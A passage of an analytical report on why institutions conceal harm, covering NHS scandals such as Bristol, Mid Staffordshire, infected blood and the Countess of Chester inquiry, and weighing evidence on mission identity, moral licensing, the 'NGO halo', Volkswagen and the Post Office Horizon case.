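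Parents saw little or none of the data. In January 1995, staff met the night before an operation on a toddler, Joshua Loveday, because several of them doubted that it should go ahead. The surgeon operated, and Joshua died. His parents had not known about the meeting. Other parents later discovered that pathologists had kept their dead children's hearts after post-mortems. Doctors had often said nothing about this to spare families distress, much like the doctors who left HIV off death certificates.

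The General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, found two surgeons and the chief executive guilty of serious professional misconduct in 1998. Kennedy was gentler, saying that Bristol was "not an account of bad people" and that the staff had cared greatly about human suffering, though some lacked insight into their own performance. His account is evidence against the theory that only callous institutions conceal harm. The staff's concern does not excuse keeping the death rates from parents, who would presumably have wanted to know them even if the surgeon was kind.

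### Mid Staffordshire

At Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust (a trust is a public body that runs one or more NHS hospitals), the harm was mostly neglect. Patients lay in soiled bedding and went without food, water and pain relief. The barrister Robert Francis chaired two inquiries into the care patients received there between 2005 and 2009. The second, a full public inquiry, reported in 2013.

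After hearing from statisticians, Francis concluded in his first report, in 2010, that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the mortality figures. He did not endorse the range of 400 to 1,200 needless deaths that newspapers often reported. That range came from comparing actual deaths with the number expected, and a gap between the two can have several causes.

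The same kind of comparison had nevertheless been a useful warning. In April 2007 a health information company, Dr Foster, published a standardised mortality ratio of 127 for the trust. A ratio of 100 means that a hospital had as many deaths as expected for its mix of patients, so Stafford had 27% more than expected. The trust attributed the result to the way clerks coded diagnoses, and the regional health authority commissioned academics to examine the method. Coding errors can distort these ratios, but Francis criticised managers for putting far more effort into questioning the statistics than into checking the wards, where patients' families could have told them what was wrong.

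He found that the trust had been preoccupied with targets, its finances and its application for foundation status, which gives a hospital more independence. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were pressing staff to falsify waiting times so the department would appear to meet a four-hour target. Colleagues threatened her, and she became afraid to walk to her car alone after a shift. Many consultants avoided speaking out.

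One death shows how the hospital handled problems it did find. In 2006 staff diagnosed a 20-year-old man with bruised ribs after a cycling accident and sent him home, and he died of a ruptured spleen. A consultant wrote an internal report that was highly critical of his care. The trust's legal department asked the consultant to remove the criticism, saying that it might add to the family's distress and that the trust would not want the press to quote it. The coroner, who had to establish how the man died, did not receive the report. Concern for the family and concern for the hospital's image both favored removing the criticism, so it is difficult to say how much each one mattered.

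### Infected blood

The infected blood disaster involved the whole health service, whereas at Bristol and Stafford the evidence of harm was in one hospital's records. The Infected Blood Inquiry, under the former judge Sir Brian Langstaff, found in 2024 that treatment had infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis and that about 3,000 had died. Most of those infected had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Around 1,250 people with bleeding disorders, including about 380 children, caught HIV from clotting products made from pooled blood donations.

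In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious disease, urged the Department of Health to withdraw clotting products made from American blood until the risk of AIDS was clearer. An expert committee decided against this in July, partly because it feared shortages. The choice was hard, since untreated bleeding can kill, and it is easier to defend than what officials and doctors told patients. Ministers kept repeating that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS. This was narrowly accurate, but it left out that their own experts thought transmission likely.

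Arthur Bloom, one of Britain's leading haemophilia doctors, gave patients similar reassurance in May 1983, writing that he knew of no proven case of AIDS among British haemophiliacs. One of his patients in Cardiff already had symptoms that suggested it. When an HIV test became available, doctors tested many patients without telling them and held back the results, in some cases for years. Some patients infected their partners in the meantime.

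Doctors long treated hepatitis C as a known complication of haemophilia treatment. Before scientists identified the virus, doctors called the disease non-A, non-B hepatitis and widely regarded it as mild, an acceptable drawback of treatment that let people with haemophilia live normally. Biopsies in Sheffield had shown serious liver damage as early as 1978, but many doctors kept describing the disease as mild, and a patient who believed them had no reason to think anyone had harmed him.

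Staff who acted before the rest of the system could also get into trouble. The transfusion centre in Newcastle started screening donors for hepatitis C in the spring of 1991, months before the agreed national date. This protected patients, but colleagues elsewhere, who were waiting so that everyone would start together, criticised the centre's director for going ahead early.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

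The most recent major inquiry combines both kinds of case, because doctors suspected a crime while others saw ordinary medical misfortune. Juries convicted Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital, of murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven others in 2015 and 2016. Lady Justice Thirlwall, an appeal court judge, published her report on the hospital's conduct on 15 September 2026.

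Letby maintains she is innocent, and dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence against her. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, is considering her case. Thirlwall did not review the convictions. Letby's lawyer, Mark McDonald, says this tainted Thirlwall's conclusions because she accepted that someone had deliberately killed the babies, according to AsiaOne's *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (2026).

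Thirlwall found that some babies would have lived if the hospital had acted earlier, a finding that depends on Letby's guilt. Thirlwall's findings about candour depend on it much less, because she judged the hospital by what its staff suspected at the time. Consultants had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on. Managers moved Letby to administrative work in July 2016 but did not call the police until May 2017. Tony Chambers, then the chief executive, denied stalling a police investigation, but Thirlwall wrote, "that was precisely what he had done".

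The parents knew none of this for years. The hospital did not tell them about the suspicions, keep them informed of its investigations or ask for their consent before sharing information with outside experts, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). Thirlwall called this "reprehensible" and also described "an exercise in spin" to avoid a referral to the police.

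Letby brought a grievance, which the hospital upheld, and in early 2017 managers had the consultants who had spoken up write her a letter of apology. The managers did not know whether she was innocent, though the apology was perhaps deserved if she was. They had settled the matter as a staff dispute before anyone with the power to investigate a crime had looked at it.

Outside bodies did little better. Thirlwall found that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions. The hospital also asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, a professional body for children's doctors, to review the unit. Thirlwall thought the college should have seen at once that this was a matter for the police. Commissioning a review can look like openness, but it also gave managers something to wait for, as the workplace investigator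 had at USA Gymnastics.

In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026), Chris Ham, who has served on the boards of several NHS organisations, reports Thirlwall's conclusion that the chief executive, medical director and nursing director had acted to protect the hospital's reputation. He thinks she was too easy on the board. The board discussed the deaths several times, and at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016 it accepted the executives' plan not to involve the police. One non-executive director objected that Letby would be a risk to patients even under supervision, but his colleagues sided with the chair. Ham concedes that part-time directors rely on executives for information and often lack the clinical knowledge to challenge them. His criticism still seems fair, since the board knew that the hospital's paediatricians were worried.

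Police are investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers. No court has reached a verdict on either.

The Thirlwall Inquiry made 17 recommendations, including a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a member of staff may be harming patients. Under the terms set out in *Chapter 45*, managers would have to act at once on any suspicion raised in good faith, even if they did not believe it and the person raising it was unsure. They could do nothing only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record why they thought so. The protocol addresses ambiguity by preventing managers from waiting until the cause is clear, but it also means that some innocent nurses and doctors will be moved off their wards.

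### Maternity care

In childbirth, too, a bad outcome can be put down to bad luck. Donna Ockenden, a senior midwife, reviewed maternity care at the Shrewsbury and Telford trust and found in 2022 that 201 babies might have survived with better care. The trust had put some serious cases through its own "high risk case reviews", apparently to avoid outside scrutiny. Bill Kirkup, a doctor who investigated the East Kent trust, reported the same year that 45 of the 65 baby deaths he examined might have been avoided. He said the trust responded to criticism with denial and treated families who raised concerns as a problem to manage.

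Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026) reported in the autumn that an independent review had found that eight babies stillborn at East Kent's hospitals between June 2025 and March 2026 might have survived with better care. The trust apologised and admitted that it had failed the families. The public heard about these deaths within about sixteen months of their happening, whereas Kirkup's report covered events going back to 2009. One review is weak evidence of a change in culture, but it suggests that a hospital can become quicker to admit harm without becoming much better at preventing it. Inquiries into NHS care in Nottingham and Sussex were still under way in September 2026, according to Ham.

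## Which conditions recur, and do they predict concealment?

Bishops, gymnastics officials and hospital managers concealed different kinds of harm, but often in similar surroundings. Six conditions come up often enough to compare.

Mission identity is the belief that harming the institution harms the people it serves. A hierarchy counts as steep if a few people at the top could stop a report, or if junior people were afraid to make one. Legal exposure is the claims, fines, prosecutions or insurance losses an institution expects if a harm becomes known. An institution controls the evidence if it alone holds the records that could reveal the harm to outsiders. Complainants have little standing if their word counts for less than that of the people they complain about. The sixth condition is that insiders, or people they hired, carried out the first investigation.

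In the table, "Found" means an inquiry's findings describe the condition, whether or not the inquiry blamed it for the silence. "Disputed" means someone contests the finding or the evidence is mixed. A dash means only that the findings described above do not cover the condition, though the inquiry may have dealt with it elsewhere.

| Case | Mission identity | Steep hierarchy | Legal exposure | Control of the evidence | Complainants with little standing | Insiders investigated first | What ended the silence |
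|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church of England, Chichester | — | Found | — | — | Found | Found | Archbishop's formal inspection, 2011 |
| John Smyth | Found | — | — | Found | — | Found | Channel 4 News, 2017 |
| Ampleforth and Downside | — | Found | — | Found | — | Found | — |
| Pennsylvania dioceses | — | Found | Found | Found | Disputed | Found | Grand jury with power to compel documents, 2018 |
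| USA Gymnastics | — | Found | Found | Disputed | Found | Found | Former gymnasts, through the police and the *Indianapolis Star*, 2016 |
| BBC and Savile | — | Found | — | — | Found | Found | ITV documentary, 2012 |
| Bristol | — | Found | — | Found | Found | Found | Anaesthetist who gathered his own figures |
| Mid Staffordshire | — | Found | — | Disputed | Found | Found | Outside company's death figures, 2007 |
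| Infected blood | — | — | Found | Found | — | Found | Court cases, then a public inquiry |
| Countess of Chester | — | Found | — | Found | Disputed | Disputed | Hospital's call to the police, 2017 |

Insiders investigated first in nearly every case, and eight of the ten institutions had a steep hierarchy. Mission identity appears only in the Smyth case, where a clergyman feared that publicity would damage the work of God. It is rare partly because the definition is strict. Inquiries often found that an institution had protected its reputation, but that alone does not count as mission identity, since cigarette companies also protect their reputations. If it did count, more than half of the cases would show mission identity.

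Two of the disputed cells show that an institution can keep a harm quiet even when the complainants are senior or outsiders hold some of the evidence. At the Countess of Chester, consultants raised the alarm, and managers had them apologise to the nurse they suspected, even though consultants normally have high standing in a hospital. At Stafford, the warning figures came from an outside company that had already published them.

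Outsiders usually exposed the concealment, and journalists did so in three of the ten cases. Leaders acted in Chichester and at the Countess of Chester, but late. Institutions may correct themselves more often than these cases suggest, because one that disclosed a harm promptly would probably never have needed an inquiry. The table also leaves out every concealment that nobody has exposed, and institutions with complete control of the evidence may be the most likely to be missing.

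### Palmer and the Australian Royal Commission

The Australian Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which began work in 2013, wanted to know why abuse cases resembled one another. It hired Donald Palmer, who studies organisational misconduct at the University of California, Davis, to examine the role of culture. Palmer, Feldman and McKibbin (2016), in *The role of organisational culture in child sexual abuse in institutional contexts*, found 4,442 works on child sexual abuse. Only 105 looked relevant to culture in institutions. The final set was 41 works, many of which mentioned the subject only in passing.

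They concluded that nobody had yet produced real evidence or theory on the question, beyond agreeing that culture was important. So they borrowed ideas from research on other wrongdoing, including fraud at the energy company Enron, and illustrated them with seven of the Commission's cases and some press reports. Proposing a theory this way is reasonable when there is so little to review, but the examples don't test it.

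According to one part of the theory, members of some organisations come to value them as ends in themselves. This tends to happen where success is hard to measure, as in a charity or an elite school, so the organisation's survival depends on seeming to embody cherished values. Members share stories about the founding, revere past leaders and hire their own former students. Eventually they feel an attack on the organisation as an attack on themselves, and they treat an allegation as a threat to manage. It would be worth testing Palmer and colleagues' suggestion that schools with good exam results and clubs with winning teams can withstand bad publicity more easily because they can point to those successes.

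They also give a more ordinary explanation that doesn't depend on devotion to the cause. Boards and funders expect senior managers to keep the organisation out of the newspapers and the courts, and many managers have been trained to do that. An organisation with small reserves may not survive even a modest legal judgment.

Palmer and colleagues' main example is Geelong Grammar, one of Australia's most expensive schools. The head of one of its campuses learned that a teacher had abused a pupil and that her predecessor had hired him knowing of earlier abuse. She wrote that if the pupil found out, "we could have a real problem on our hands". Palmer and colleagues read this as concern mainly for the school. They are probably right, but she also called it her "nightmare" that her predecessor had let the man take boys away for a weekend, which could express horror at the risk to the boys.

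*Nature and cause* (2017), a volume of the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse's final report, sorts the institutional factors into culture, daily operations and physical or online surroundings. Several of these factors match the columns of the table, including reputation, secrecy, hierarchy, a failure to listen to children and a lack of outside oversight. The Commission also found concern for financial interests in non-government schools, according to *Royal commission into child sexual abuse highlights governance failings*, a summary from Australia's institute for company directors (AICD).

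In one of the Commission's examples, a tennis association took legal advice to "close ranks" behind a decision not to act against an alleged abuser, although its own investigation had favoured the complainant's account. A witness told the Commission that Jehovah's Witnesses got rid of notes to keep them out of "the wrong hands". At a church school, a senior pastor who chaired the church board knew of every complaint about a teacher over seven years and deliberately kept them from the board.

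Much of the volume, however, is about why abuse happens, which is a separate question from why institutions hide it. Poor staff screening may let an abuser in without making anyone more likely to cover up for him. The Royal Commission also described the research on risk factors in institutions as inconsistent and limited. It warned that abuse can happen without any identified risk factor, and that a risk factor can be present without any abuse. In its view, the factors contribute to abuse in combination, which is plausible but makes it hard to say how much any one of them matters.

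### Institutional betrayal

Psychologists have tried to measure this kind of conduct by asking the people it affects. In *Institutional Betrayal*, Smith and Freyd use the title phrase for harm that an institution does to someone who trusts or depends on it. The harm can come from an action, such as punishing someone for complaining, or from an omission, such as failing to investigate. It can look like a single lapse or an established pattern, and what first looks like a lapse may come to look like a pattern as more victims come forward.

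Their questionnaire originally had seven items. It asks, for example, whether an institution made an experience hard to report, responded inadequately, covered it up or punished the person. It does not ask whether people felt betrayed, since someone who depends on an institution may be slow to see its conduct as betrayal.

Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, gave the questionnaire to 345 college women. Of these, 233 had had at least one unwanted sexual experience, and 46% of the 233 also reported institutional betrayal, according to the University of Oregon's *Institutional betrayal magnifies post-trauma effects of unwanted sexual activity* (2013). The women who reported betrayal scored worst on four measures of after-effects, including anxiety and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings).

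Later studies found similar results. *Isn't high school bad enough already?* reports that people with higher betrayal scores for their high school also had more trauma symptoms. Adams-Clark and Freyd (2021), in *COVID-19-related institutional betrayal associated with trauma symptoms among undergraduate students*, extended the idea to a large American university's handling of the pandemic. *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal* studied people who had experienced sexual harassment at work, and found that betrayal scores predicted symptoms of depression even after controlling for gender and earlier trauma. Scores for "institutional courage", roughly the opposite conduct, did not add to the prediction.

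In that result, "predicted" means only that people with higher betrayal scores tended to report more symptoms. The causation could run partly the other way if people who are suffering more remember their institution's response as worse.

More importantly, these studies examine how betrayal affects people, while we need to know which institutions will betray them. Covering up is only one of the seven items in Smith and Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ)*, so a high score need not involve concealment. The IBQ does record how strongly the people who were harmed identify with the institution, but mission identity matters most in the managers who decide whether to tell them.

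Smith and Freyd list traits of institutions that betray their members, such as strict membership requirements, high prestige and a habit of putting reputation first. They drew the list from institutions already associated with serious or frequent allegations of abuse. They caution that the list is incomplete and that an institution without these traits can still betray its members.

### Why recurrence is not prediction

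Governments set up inquiries after a concealment has come to light. Looking for what these cases have in common is therefore selecting on the outcome, because all of them involve concealment. A condition found in every case could still be useless for predicting concealment, since it may be just as common in institutions that behaved well.

Suppose that 1,000 institutions each discover a serious harm, and that 100 conceal it and 900 disclose it promptly. These invented figures show who investigated first.

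| | Concealed | Disclosed promptly | Share that concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders investigated first | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Outsiders investigated first | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| All institutions | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Insiders investigated first at 95% of the institutions that concealed the harm and at 95% of those that disclosed it. The risk of concealment is therefore 10% whether or not insiders investigated first, so this condition does not predict it.

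If inquiries examine ten of the 100 concealments, chosen at random, there is about a 58% chance that insiders investigated first in all ten. In that case, the ten reports would probably all recommend outside investigators. That might be good advice, since a condition can contribute to a harm but still be too common to predict it, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but is present in every house.

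If insiders had instead investigated first at only 300 of the 900 institutions that disclosed promptly, the risk of concealment would be 95 in 395 (24%) where insiders went first and 5 in 605 (less than 1%) where outsiders did. The condition would then be a strong predictor of concealment, but the inquiries' ten reports would be the same, because nothing would have changed among the 100 concealments. The missing information is about the institutions that disclosed promptly, which inquiries seldom have reason to examine.

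The real table has this problem too, because ten scandals cannot show how often the same conditions lead to a prompt report. Most organisations probably look into a complaint themselves before calling anyone, and most large ones have a hierarchy. The scandals can still show that a condition is not necessary for concealment. Low standing is one example, since the consultants at the Countess of Chester did not have it.

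Hindsight makes the pattern look stronger than it is. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was. Palmer and colleagues warn that observers often see unethical behaviour as fully calculated after the fact, when the people involved had acted gradually and with partial information. They were writing about abusers, but the warning applies equally to managers. A memo about protecting the hospital's good name looks sinister after a scandal, but hospitals that had no scandal probably have similar memos that were never examined in public.

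Inquiries and researchers also read one another's work. Palmer and colleagues built their theory partly on the Commission's cases, and the Commission then cited their work to explain the same cases. Both use the testimony of the same woman, a former resident of a youth detention centre in Victoria, to argue that abuse had come to seem normal there. New Zealand's inquiry into abuse in care keeps a numbered copy of the Australian volume on its website. Learning from earlier inquiries is sensible, but investigators who have read that reputation and hierarchy matter will look for them, so ten reports that agree may contain fewer than ten independent judgements.

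None of this makes the individual findings false. The Pennsylvania dioceses' secret archives existed regardless of what the grand jury had read beforehand, and a clergyman's explanation of why he kept quiet is evidence about his reasons even if he gives it decades later. Case studies are useful for showing how a condition can lead to concealment, but to find out how often it does, researchers also have to look at institutions that disclosed harms promptly.

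### Evidence that would be better

The most direct approach would be to match each institution that concealed a harm with a similar one that promptly reported the same kind of harm. A study of professional cycling comes close to this design, though its subject is doping. Palmer and Yenkey (2015), whose results Palmer and colleagues summarise, estimated how likely individual riders in the 2010 Tour de France were to have used banned drugs before the race. Because they studied riders in general and not only those who were caught, they could compare teams.

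Riders on French-based teams with mainly French riders were less likely to have doped, presumably because French media and public opinion were strongly against it. A rider was more likely to have doped if his most suspicious teammate probably had. Riders on teams that took a strong public stand against doping, such as The High Road, were about as likely to have doped as other riders. A study of scandals alone might have made these teams look unusually hypocritical.

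Researchers could also compare dioceses or hospitals within one system, where doctrine, law and funding are much the same. They would need to know how the dioceses differed, and Steinfels complained that the Pennsylvania grand jury had blurred those differences. If dioceses with more independent safeguarding staff went to the police sooner, that would be much better evidence about what predicts concealment than another list of failings they all shared.

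Harm that an institution has not disclosed is hard to measure. A hospital that reports 40 errors may be less safe than one that reports ten, or it may just disclose a larger share of its errors. Suppose outside reviewers check the patients' records and find 50 errors at the first hospital and 40 at the second. The first has disclosed 80% of its errors and the second 25%, so the first is more open, although its published figures look worse.

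Comparing an institution with its own past holds many things constant. Palmer and colleagues describe how Geelong Grammar responded slowly and weakly to repeated abuse by staff between 1940 and 2000, sometimes only questioning the abuser and letting him stay. In 2007 the school learned that a teacher had photographed up girls' skirts on a field trip. It investigated at once, then reported him to the police and suspended him. The school was still old, expensive and proud of its reputation, and insiders still carried out the initial investigation. Palmer and colleagues attribute the different response to a change in how Australian society regarded child abuse, but this is a single incident, and a better headteacher or clearer facts could also explain it.

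A rule change would be a stronger test if it applied to only some institutions. Suppose one region requires hospitals to tell patients about serious errors, and the average notification lag there falls from 90 days to 40. In a neighbouring region without the rule, the lag falls from 90 days to 70 over the same period. Since the lag fell by 20 days without the rule, the rule accounts for about 30 of the 50 days, and only if the two regions would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

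## Does a protective mission make concealment more likely?

Mission identity is the only one of the six conditions that is especially characteristic of institutions that care for people. Others, such as a steep hierarchy or fear of lawsuits, can occur in any large company. If mission identity encourages concealment, a sincere charity could be less open than a business that cares only about profit. It appeared in just one of the ten cases, which is weak evidence of how often it matters, but psychologists have run relevant experiments, and commercial scandals offer a comparison.

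### The argument for silence

People at a protective institution might reason that it does a great deal of good, and that a scandal would make it lose money, staff and trust, so it could do less. They conclude that keeping quiet protects the people they serve. Someone can reach this conclusion without thinking about their own job, and may even feel noble about keeping the secret.

Suppose a charity clinic treats 1,000 patients a year, and its director learns that one of the doctors has abused a patient. She expects that telling the public would cost the clinic a tenth of its donations for two years, leaving 200 people untreated. If she says nothing and nobody finds out, the clinic can still treat them.

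Her calculation leaves out the doctor's future victims, who are harder to picture than the patients in the waiting room. Even if she dismisses him, he may find work among people who have no reason to watch him. About three quarters of John Smyth's known victims were in Africa, where he moved after English clergymen had decided to keep his abuse quiet.

She also assumes that nobody will find out. Donors who later discovered a cover-up might be angrier about the silence than about the doctor, and the clinic might lose 40% of its donations for two years, or 800 treatments. Silence saves treatments only if the chance of exposure is below 25% (200 divided by 800), even before counting anyone else the doctor harms. The chance of exposure also grows with time, because former patients and staff can still speak up after the director has retired.

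Finally, the director is judging the worth of her own clinic. The 200 patients go untreated only if nobody else would treat them. If donors moved their money to a nearby hospital, the loss might be close to zero. She is badly placed to judge this because she has given her career to the clinic, and her silence keeps donors and regulators from judging it themselves.

With different numbers, silence could produce the better outcome, for example if the clinic were the only one for hundreds of miles and the doctor were dead. But most people would still think that a patient has a claim to know what the clinic has learned about her treatment. And if an institution allows exceptions for cases like this, the people deciding which cases qualify will usually be those with the most to lose from disclosure.

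### Weighing, disbelief and licensing

The clinic director believes the allegation and deliberately weighs it against the mission. Other people never weigh it, because they can't believe that a good colleague would do such a thing. Churchgoers who saw priests as beyond reproach, for example, didn't believe allegations against them.

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have recently behaved well to allow themselves to behave worse afterwards, as if they had earned the right to. It can affect a manager who believes the allegation and isn't worried about the mission. After years of good work, he takes less care in deciding whether to tell the family.

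These mechanisms call for different remedies. A director who is weighing the damage disclosure would do might change her mind if exposure became more likely. A higher risk of exposure wouldn't sway a colleague who is sure there is nothing to expose. He needs a rule that makes him act on suspicions he doesn't share, such as the one-page protocol that the Thirlwall Inquiry recommended. Disbelief is also harder to detect afterwards, because it can look like ordinary ignorance, whereas a director who weighed the damage may have left a memo about reputation in the files.

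### Does good conduct loosen restraint?

In a typical licensing experiment, some participants do or recall something good while others do something neutral. The researchers then give everyone a chance to behave badly, for example by cheating for money.

Early summaries of this research supported the theory. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024), a set of slides on the evidence, cites a 2015 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But Kuper and Bott noted in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* that several large replications found a much smaller effect or none. *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (Rotella and Barclay, 2020) also failed to find the effect.

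A newer meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), pooled 155 results from 21,770 participants and found an average effect of 0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing did not exist. The true effect is probably smaller, because the average was 0.26 in published studies but 0.02 in unpublished ones, and correcting for publication bias moved the overall estimate slightly below zero.

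The exception was among participants who knew that others could see their responses. For them the effect was 0.65, and 0.51 after the correction. Among participants whom nobody observed, it was 0.13 before the correction and about zero after. The observed group had only 546 people, and its corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. Still, the difference suggests that good deeds mainly reassure people about how they look to others.

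This counts against a well-known use of the theory. In IMD's *Scandals in the non-profit sector*, the social psychologist Jennifer Jordan suggests that admiration for aid workers may have made some of them feel licensed to commit abuse. She argues that licensing has little to do with how outsiders see a person, which is hard to reconcile with the newer results. Her suggestion is also about why people commit abuse, so it doesn't explain why their employers stay silent about it.

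A manager who deletes an email alone resembles the unobserved participants, so licensing probably explains little of his behavior. A board that agrees to stay quiet is a bit more like the observed group, since its members have reputations with one another. But donating or choosing whom to hire in an experiment is very different from deciding whether to tell parents why their baby died.

Some earlier findings point the other way. Donnelly lists studies in which people who had made a sacrifice, or who thought of a good deed as a commitment, went on behaving well. Nurses and charity workers seem to fit that description. She adds that researchers don't understand very well when to expect licensing and when to expect consistency.

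### Working for a good employer

Two groups of researchers have tested whether people behave worse when their employer does good. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers for a real job and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. This led 24% more workers to neglect their main duties. List and Momeni interpret this as moral licensing, in which the firm's good deeds make workers feel freer to misbehave.

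*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018), which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that the result depended on the wording. Workers shirked significantly more only when the firm said it was donating on behalf of everyone who worked on the project, which few real companies say about their giving. Without that phrase, the effect was not statistically significant.

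Burbano and Chiles ran their own experiment, in which online workers had to leave five voicemails. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could check who had called. Workers who heard about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, though they were no less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned.

They then ran a larger experiment with 3,907 workers (*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, 2022). This time, workers entered information into websites that the researchers owned. About 20% skipped at least one entry. Messages about the employer's values cut that share by about three percentage points, but the reduction was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. The messages had a smaller effect when workers also expected monitoring, possibly because monitoring made them feel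 less trusted.

These experiments give little reason to think that a good employer makes people behave badly. But they all measured workers cheating their employer, whereas concealment usually helps the employer, at least for a while, and harms the victim. If a message about shared values makes people more loyal, it could make them less likely to pad their expenses but more willing to keep the organisation's secrets. So Burbano and Chiles's results are weaker evidence for candour than they appear.

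### The NGO halo

Research on charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) addresses the question more directly. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs, 2024) proposes that staff can glorify their organisation's mission, morals and people, and that this "NGO halo" leads to unethical conduct in three ways. In moral justification, the mission seems to excuse the means, as in the clinic director's reasoning. In moral superiority, staff put the organisation's own values above the law or social norms. An abbey that handles abuse by its own rules instead of calling the police might be an example. In moral naivety, staff trust one another so much that they neglect oversight and dismiss misconduct as unbelievable.

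*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) tested the idea with 34 interviews of NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo: 45% through naivety, 25% through superiority and 22% through justification.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. Every case involved unethical behaviour, so the study has the same weakness as the inquiries, and the researchers sorted the cases using the theory they were testing. Interviews with bank employees might also reveal plenty of misplaced trust in colleagues. The split between mechanisms is more useful. If it is roughly right, disbelief is about twice as common as deliberate weighing, and people who look only for incriminating memos will miss most of the problem.

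In a 2023 survey of 256 charity employees, many saw their cause as "sacred", according to Rotterdam School of Management's *How charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*. De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, developed a scale to measure the halo and found a statistically significant association with unethical behaviour. This means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a significant association can still be weak. It also doesn't show which came first, since people who have gone along with something dubious may talk up the mission to justify it. Unethical behaviour also includes much more than hiding a harm.

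De Bruin Cardoso recommends balancing trust between colleagues with codes of conduct and whistleblowing procedures, which seems sensible for any employer regardless of the statistics.

### Volkswagen and the Post Office

Volkswagen had no protective mission, yet it concealed its diesel cars' true emissions for years. This counts against the halo as the main cause of concealment, because organisations without a protective mission should then conceal less. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* describes a scheme to deceive regulators and customers that ran from about May 2006 to November 2015. As part of it, Volkswagen sold some 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed that the cars' emissions on the road did not match the test results. When regulators confronted Volkswagen,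 it denied using the software before admitting it in September 2015, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported.

Volkswagen also destroyed documents and was convicted of obstruction of justice for it, according to the US Department of Justice. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and the Los Angeles Times put the total cost of the scandal at about $21 billion. Volkswagen made the same mistake as the clinic director on a much larger scale, but it was protecting sales.

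Volkswagen did make some moral claim, since it had advertised the cars as "clean diesel", as the US attorney general pointed out in remarks quoted by Texas Public Radio (2017). But a green advertising slogan is very different from a hospital's duty to its patients. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Volkswagen set out to cheat, whereas hospitals more often discover harm that nobody intended.

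The British Post Office is a closer match. Around September 1999, it began installing an accounting system called Horizon, made by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded the money from the postmasters who ran its branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could produce false figures. Postmasters began complaining almost at once. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known about the errors. Yet for years the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. A group of about 555 claimants won two judgments against the Post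 Office in 2019, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025.

Williams has not yet set out the evidence behind his findings on who knew of the errors. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is giving people he criticises a chance to respond before it publishes the remaining volumes. So it is too early to say how much of the silence was deliberate. Many witnesses were very reluctant to accept that Post Office staff had known. They may have been protecting themselves, but some may have sincerely trusted the system, just as people can refuse to believe bad news about a priest.

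Caring for postmasters was hardly the Post Office's central purpose, and it treated them as suspects, though it provides a public service and its staff may well have been proud of that. The two scandals show that an institution can conceal a harm for years without much of a protective mission. They don't show that businesses conceal as often as charities or hospitals do, because they aren't a random sample.

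Until someone makes a fairer comparison, the simplest reading is that a protective mission mostly changes how people justify concealment. Car executives can tell themselves that they are protecting jobs, and church leaders that they are protecting the work of God. A mission might also make ordinary staff willing to keep secrets that a business would have to pay them to keep, though this is a guess.

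### The case that mission promotes candour

A protective mission may also make institutions more open. People who care about patients or children choose to work with them, and they should be the first to object when the institution does harm. They can quote its public promise to their managers. Breaking that promise also exposes the institution to harsher judgment for hypocrisy. *Letting People Off the Hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) reports experiments in which people were more forgiving of someone who had done good deeds, but excused a blatant wrong only if it was in a different area from those deeds. A children's charity that covers up child abuse can therefore expect little credit for its work with children.

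A public standard also makes the original harm more embarrassing to disclose. Suppose the invented clinic had publicly promised to protect its patients from abuse. If donors punished a discovered cover-up twice as hard, the clinic would lose 1,600 treatments, and silence would save treatments only if the chance of exposure was below 12.5%. But if donors also punished disclosure twice as hard, disclosing would lose the clinic 400 treatments and the threshold would return to 25%. A public standard therefore encourages candour only if it raises the penalty for a cover-up by a larger proportion than the penalty for disclosure.

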